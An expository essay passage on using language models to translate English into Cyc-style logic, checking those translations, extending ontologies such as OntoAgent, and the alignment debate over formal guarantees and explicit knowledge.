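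The case for training language models on Cyc's assertions has weakened, since models have learned everyday facts, such as facts about cats, without them. Nearly all the other proposals depend on translation, because Cyc can't check or extend an English sentence until a person or program has turned it into CycL.

### From garbled CycL to believable mistakes

Lenat's team tried this with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. They asked it for a CycL version of the question whether you had touched a blue object in the capital of France on 25 September 2022. Here is the answer, with the variables renamed and a few lines left out:

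```
(thereExists ?OBJ
  (and
    (isa ?OBJ BlueObject)
    (located ?OBJ (CityFn ParisFrance))
    (thereExists ?DAY
      (and
        (dayOfDate ?DAY 25)
        (touched ?OBJ ?DAY)))))
```

At first glance this amazed the team. Then they noticed that the date was touching the blue object and that "you" had disappeared. Several predicates also had the wrong names, or the wrong number or type of arguments. Lenat and Marcus still thought it might be close enough for Cyc to repair using the original English. Cyc's checks on argument types would at least have caught many of these errors.

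They also suggested a way to train a better translator. Cyc could turn one of its assertions into English with its templates and ask the model to translate the English back. The original assertion would serve as the correct answer. Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Formal and Natural Language Token Embeddings in Fine-Tuned Models*, did something similar with the ontology SUMO. They generated about 6 million pairs of English sentences and logical formulas from SUMO's roughly 20,000 terms, and trained two small, older language models on them.

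The models kept inventing terms, such as "BatAnimal" where SUMO has "BatMammal". SUMO's terms look like English words, which helps people read them but hindered the models, because they had already learned from ordinary text which English words go together. So the researchers replaced every term with five random letters. "Historian", for example, became "AJOFN". McDermott had recommended such names for a different reason, to stop programmers from fooling themselves. On 100 test sentences, the share of translations with valid grammar and only real terms rose from 8% to 70% for the better model. On sentences from policy documents, it rose from 4% to 62%.

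A formula can have valid grammar and use real terms but still be a wrong translation, and Thompson and colleagues didn't measure whether the formulas meant the same as the sentences. Other researchers have measured this for first-order logic, usually by using a solver to check whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked the reference formulas in these two widely used test sets and found that about 42% were wrong in each. Human experts wrote the formulas in FOLIO, and GPT-4 wrote those in MALLS. Correcting the references raised the models' scores by 11 to 23 percentage points.

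Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, tested three small models on long sentences designed to be difficult. Here is how the results compare:

| Model | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, ordinary SUMO names | 100 varied sentences | 8% with valid grammar and terms | Thompson and colleagues |
| Flan-T5, random letters | The same sentences | 70% with valid grammar and terms | Thompson and colleagues |
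| GPT-4o-mini | FOLIO, corrected | 62% with the right meaning | Brunello and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 | FOLIO, corrected | 74% with the right meaning | Brunello and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 | FOLIO, corrected, unambiguous sentences only | 83% with the right meaning | Brunello and colleagues |
| Three small models | Long, difficult sentences | 23% with the right meaning | Clark and Katz |

None of these is among the strongest models of 2026, which probably do better. But Brunello and colleagues made the task easier than Cyc's, because they gave the models the vocabulary to use. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of the field, explain why that matters. "Every student passed some exam" could become either of these, written here in CycL's style:

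```
(implies (isa ?X Student)
  (thereExists ?Y
    (and (isa ?Y Exam) (passed ?X ?Y))))

(implies (isa ?X Student)
  (passedSomeExam ?X))
```

Both are acceptable translations, but the second can't represent which exam a student passed. If a model translates one sentence in the first style and the next in the second, the system can't combine the two assertions, and a query that needs both will get no answer. The survey found no work that directly evaluates how well a translator chooses its vocabulary.

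Vocabulary also causes many of the errors that people do find. *Quizzing the Translation* (2026) describes an audit of 434 translations by GPT-4.1 and a smaller model. The audit confirmed 29 errors, 14 of them because the translation used different vocabulary from the reference. In *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates text into a logic about time, missing vocabulary was the main obstacle to formalising laws.

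An ontologist at Cycorp also had to choose a microtheory and decide whether an assertion was default-true. First-order logic has neither microtheories nor default truth, so a model could score 100% on these tests without making either decision.

### A valid proof about the wrong historian

Thompson and colleagues print a formula for the sentence "The historian is not awake right now." With its variables renamed, it is:

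```
(not
  (exists (?X)
    (and
      (attribute ?X Historian)
      (equal ?NOW Now)
      (holdsDuring ?NOW
        (attribute ?X Awake)))))
```

The sentence is about one particular historian. The formula means that there is no historian anywhere who is awake right now. Suppose a museum's computer receives this message about its night-shift historian, and translates it the same way. Somebody then asks whether Ben, a historian in another city, is awake:

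1. No historian is awake right now.
2. Ben is a historian.
3. Therefore Ben is not awake right now.

The proof is valid, so any proof checker will accept it. The grammar is also correct, and all the terms exist. A check for contradictions will catch the mistake only if the knowledge base contains an assertion that some historian is awake. If researchers train the translator on pairs like this one, it will learn the mistake.

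A person who saw an accurate English version, "no historian is awake right now", would catch the error immediately. But the veterans who tested KRAKEN approved faulty queries because Cyc translated them into English imprecisely. Having a second model check the first is not reliably better. Clark and Katz asked small models to judge translations of their long sentences. The best model accepted nearly 99% of the correct translations, but also half of those in which the researchers had planted a mistake.

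Clark and Katz's own tool, FOL-Proof, works differently:

1. A hand-built grammar of English derives the possible readings of a sentence. "Every student read a book" has two, depending on whether they all read the same one.
2. A fixed set of rules turns each reading into logic.
3. A solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them.
4. If it is, the tool accepts the formula. If the search was complete and found no match, it rejects it. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

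The researchers then let a reasoning program answer questions only when FOL-Proof had accepted every sentence involved. Every answer was correct, but the program answered only a quarter of one set of about 20,000 questions, and 57% and 70% of the two other sets. With unchecked translations, it answered about 90% of the first set, but got 13% of all the questions in that set wrong. Which approach is better depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

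Even this tool can accept the historian mistake in a slightly different sentence. For sentences like "some historian is not awake", it accepted formulas meaning that no historian is awake. Clark and Katz point out that English grammar permits this reading, but people rarely intend it. Choosing the right reading requires judging what the speaker probably meant, which takes some of the common sense Cyc was supposed to provide.

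### What companies have built

Commercial systems mostly apply these ideas to a single set of written rules, which has fewer terms and possible readings. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, for example, use a language model to turn a policy document into rules, each written formally and in English, so that a program can check answers against them. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes training a smaller model to do this kind of translation at a fifth to a twentieth of the running cost.

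This is similar to the proposal that Cyc check a model's output, but without Cyc's millions of assertions. A shop can check whether its chatbot has promised a refund that the shop's policy forbids, and someone there can read the whole policy, which nobody can do with Cyc. But the policy won't help with a question that nobody considered when writing it, such as whether a customer can return only part of a table.

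Stephen Wolfram's company has built another system related to the proposal. Lenat and Marcus mentioned its early extension to ChatGPT as similar in spirit. *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (Wolfram, 2026) describes several ways for a language model to pass calculations to the company's software instead of attempting them itself. As with Cyc, a correct result depends on the model translating the question correctly.

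Cycorp advertises natural-language interfaces and offers Cyc as a base for other developers to build on, or as a "Knowledge Layer" for a whole company. Nobody seems to have published measurements of Cyc working with a current language model, so the closest evidence comes from projects with other hand-built ontologies.

### Nine dictionary entries and a fuse

One of those projects is OntoAgent, whose builders spent three decades developing its roughly 9,000 concepts and 30,000 English word senses. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, used the language model Claude 4.5 to extend it. They gave the system a short text about replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. OntoAgent's language analyser flagged six words it didn't have, including "holder", and the model proposed entries for them.

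For "holder", the model had the sentence "Insert the fuse into the holder" and OntoAgent's information that things are inserted into physical objects or places. It looked at related words such as "socket" and "bracket" and the concepts they belonged to, then proposed that a holder is a container used for holding. In all, it produced nine dictionary entries and two new concepts, all of which passed the automatic checks.

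One of them shows what the checks can miss. The model linked "fuse" to OntoAgent's concept for a circuit breaker, with some added restrictions. The link is useful because both interrupt an electric current. But you can reset a tripped circuit breaker, while you have to replace a blown fuse, which is what the text was about. If somebody later adds the rule that circuit breakers can be reset, the system may conclude that a blown fuse can be too, unless the restrictions prevent it. The checks could confirm that a circuit breaker is a physical object and can be part of a panel, but not that it was the right concept.

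Nirenburg and colleagues accept an existing concept when it is good enough for the task, because creating a new one for every word would make the ontology harder to maintain. They describe the experiment as a first test and didn't measure accuracy on a larger scale. In the long run, they want people to check entries instead of writing them. Sowa (2026), in *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*, describes a similar preference for deriving knowledge from sources, now with language models, over writing it by hand.

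Checking assertions is faster than writing them, but it still takes time. Cycorp's reviewers once checked 609 simple statements or 20 rules an hour. At those speeds, if a language model proposed another 30 million assertions, enough to double Cyc, checking them would take 25 person-years if they were all simple statements and 750 if they were all rules. Building Cyc took about 2,000. A model could therefore save a great deal of labour, but the people in charge would be under pressure to skip some of the checking.

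People could ask another model which assertions most need review. In their audit of translations, Brunello and colleagues found that such guidance let people bring a test set to 90% accuracy by reviewing less than a fifth of it. At that accuracy, 3 million of the 30 million new assertions in the knowledge base would still be wrong. If the errors were independent, an argument that used ten of the new assertions would have a 35% chance of containing no errors.

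The reviewers won't always agree either. In the audit of GPT-4.1's translations, two people agreed 84% of the time on whether a translation was correct. When a model generates a candidate assertion from its general training, Cyc can record which model produced it and when, but not the original source. This is less than Lenat and Marcus wanted from a record of sources.

### When the explanation reads better than the proof

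Lenat and Marcus also wanted language models to improve Cyc's English, with people judging the results at first. Cyc's explanation of the answer about Ben might be "No historian is awake right now. Ben is a historian. Therefore Ben is not awake right now." This is clumsy, but the first sentence makes the mistake obvious. A language model that could also see the original message might write, "Ben isn't awake, because the museum's message says the historian is asleep." That sounds more natural, but it suggests that the message was about Ben and hides the error, which is still in the proof.

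SRI's handwritten explanations in Project Halo could differ from the system's reasoning in the same way, but an engineer wrote each one in advance. A language model can write a new explanation for every answer, so there is no fixed set to check.

Nirenburg and colleagues give a detailed, sensible account of how Claude 4.5 arrived at "container" for "holder", but they call it a "rational reconstruction" and don't claim that the model really worked that way. They hope to turn such accounts into ordinary programs whose steps people could inspect.

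Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found a way to limit the problem for access policies, which set out who can do what in a company's cloud systems. The language models they tested explained such policies fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. Their tool formally works out which requests a policy allows, and a language model then simplifies the description. The tool measures how closely the simplified version matches the formal one, and shows users the formal one if the match isn't close enough. When people were tested on reviewing policy changes, the tool raised their accuracy on the hardest part from 39% to 93%.

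This is strong evidence that a model can make formal material easier to understand when a program checks the model's wording against the original. The check works for access policies because the tool can measure how many requests get different results under the two descriptions, but nobody has an equivalent measure for an English paragraph about why a parent is smiling.

### Plans for an open successor

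In 2025, more than 50 researchers, including Forbus and some who had worked on Cyc, met to discuss what kind of knowledge resource AI now needs. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, report wide agreement that the resource should be open source, with a licence that lets anyone use it, to avoid some of the barriers that limited Cyc's use. They want separate modules of knowledge that a programmer can install with one command and try out without a licence. Most participants wanted a nonprofit foundation to run the resource.

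Language models could supply knowledge, interview experts about theirs, and help people add to the resource. The researchers thought people should still review what the models produce. They also wanted tests to cover the steps and the individual pieces of knowledge behind an answer, and suggested using Cyc to generate such tests.

This would remove many of the obstacles Conesa's team encountered with ResearchCyc. Smaller modules would also be easier to read than one enormous knowledge base. But a useful application may need dozens of modules by different authors, and two modules may use "adult" in different senses. The researchers call for shared conventions and consistency where possible, but their paper is a plan and has no results yet.

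### What a checked proof guarantees

The most impressive examples of AI combined with formal logic are in mathematics. An AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker then verifies every step. For example, an AI might prove in this way that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds.

People can trust such a proof without following it if they check that the formal statement matches the problem and that the definitions are right, because the proof checker verifies the steps. This answers much of the worry about arguments that are too long to read. If a good proof checker verified Cyc's thousand-step arguments, nobody would have to spend three hours looking for a faulty step.

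But a checker guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If the equations predict that water reaches infinite speed, they have stopped describing real water, and no proof checker could discover that from the proof. Mathematicians can leave this problem to physicists because their theorem is about the equations, but Cyc's users want conclusions that are true of the real world. If Ana is at home in bed during her shift, the premise that people on a shift are at work doesn't hold for her that day, yet a checker would still approve the proof that she is at the bakery.

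Mathematicians also share a short list of axioms, and specialists can study the statement of an important theorem for weeks. A system that reasons about everyday life draws on millions of assertions that are only usually true, and it may need a new translation for every sentence it receives.

### The argument among alignment researchers

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how much explicit knowledge would help. Some want formal guarantees. Brunello and colleagues' survey gives the need for such guarantees as one reason to improve translation into logic, citing Dalrymple and others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes that a powerful AI should come with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a proof that its actions meet the specification. The AI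 could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as people could inspect the world model and check the proof.

The best argument for this side is that people can find and correct mistakes in explicit knowledge. If a system wrongly treats fuses as circuit breakers, someone can find the entry and change it. In a neural network, as Nirenburg and colleagues point out, the error is spread over millions of numbers. Lenat and Marcus applied the same reasoning to ethics. They wanted everyone affected by an AI to be able to inspect its ethical rules, and thought this was one of the few principles that should never change.

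Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, has long been sceptical of hand-written symbols. In his essay *Truly Part of You* (2007), he took up McDermott's complaint about symbols, such as HAPPINESS, whose names suggest more understanding than the program has.

This matters most for the rules that alignment researchers care about. If an AI has the rule that it must not harm people, everyone can read the rule and nearly everyone will approve of it. But whether the AI counts a painful vaccination as harm, or a lie that nobody discovers, depends on all the other assertions that mention harm. A person who reads only the rule may therefore feel reassured without knowing what the AI will do.

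Supporters can reply that those other assertions are open to inspection too, and that a neural network also needs some concept of harm, which is much harder to examine. This helps anyone investigating a particular decision. But Chaudhri and colleagues, who want to build a large new knowledge resource, acknowledge that such resources become harder for casual users to understand as they grow. They suggest that language models could act as go-betweens. Users would then rely on a model they can't inspect to tell them what the resource contains.
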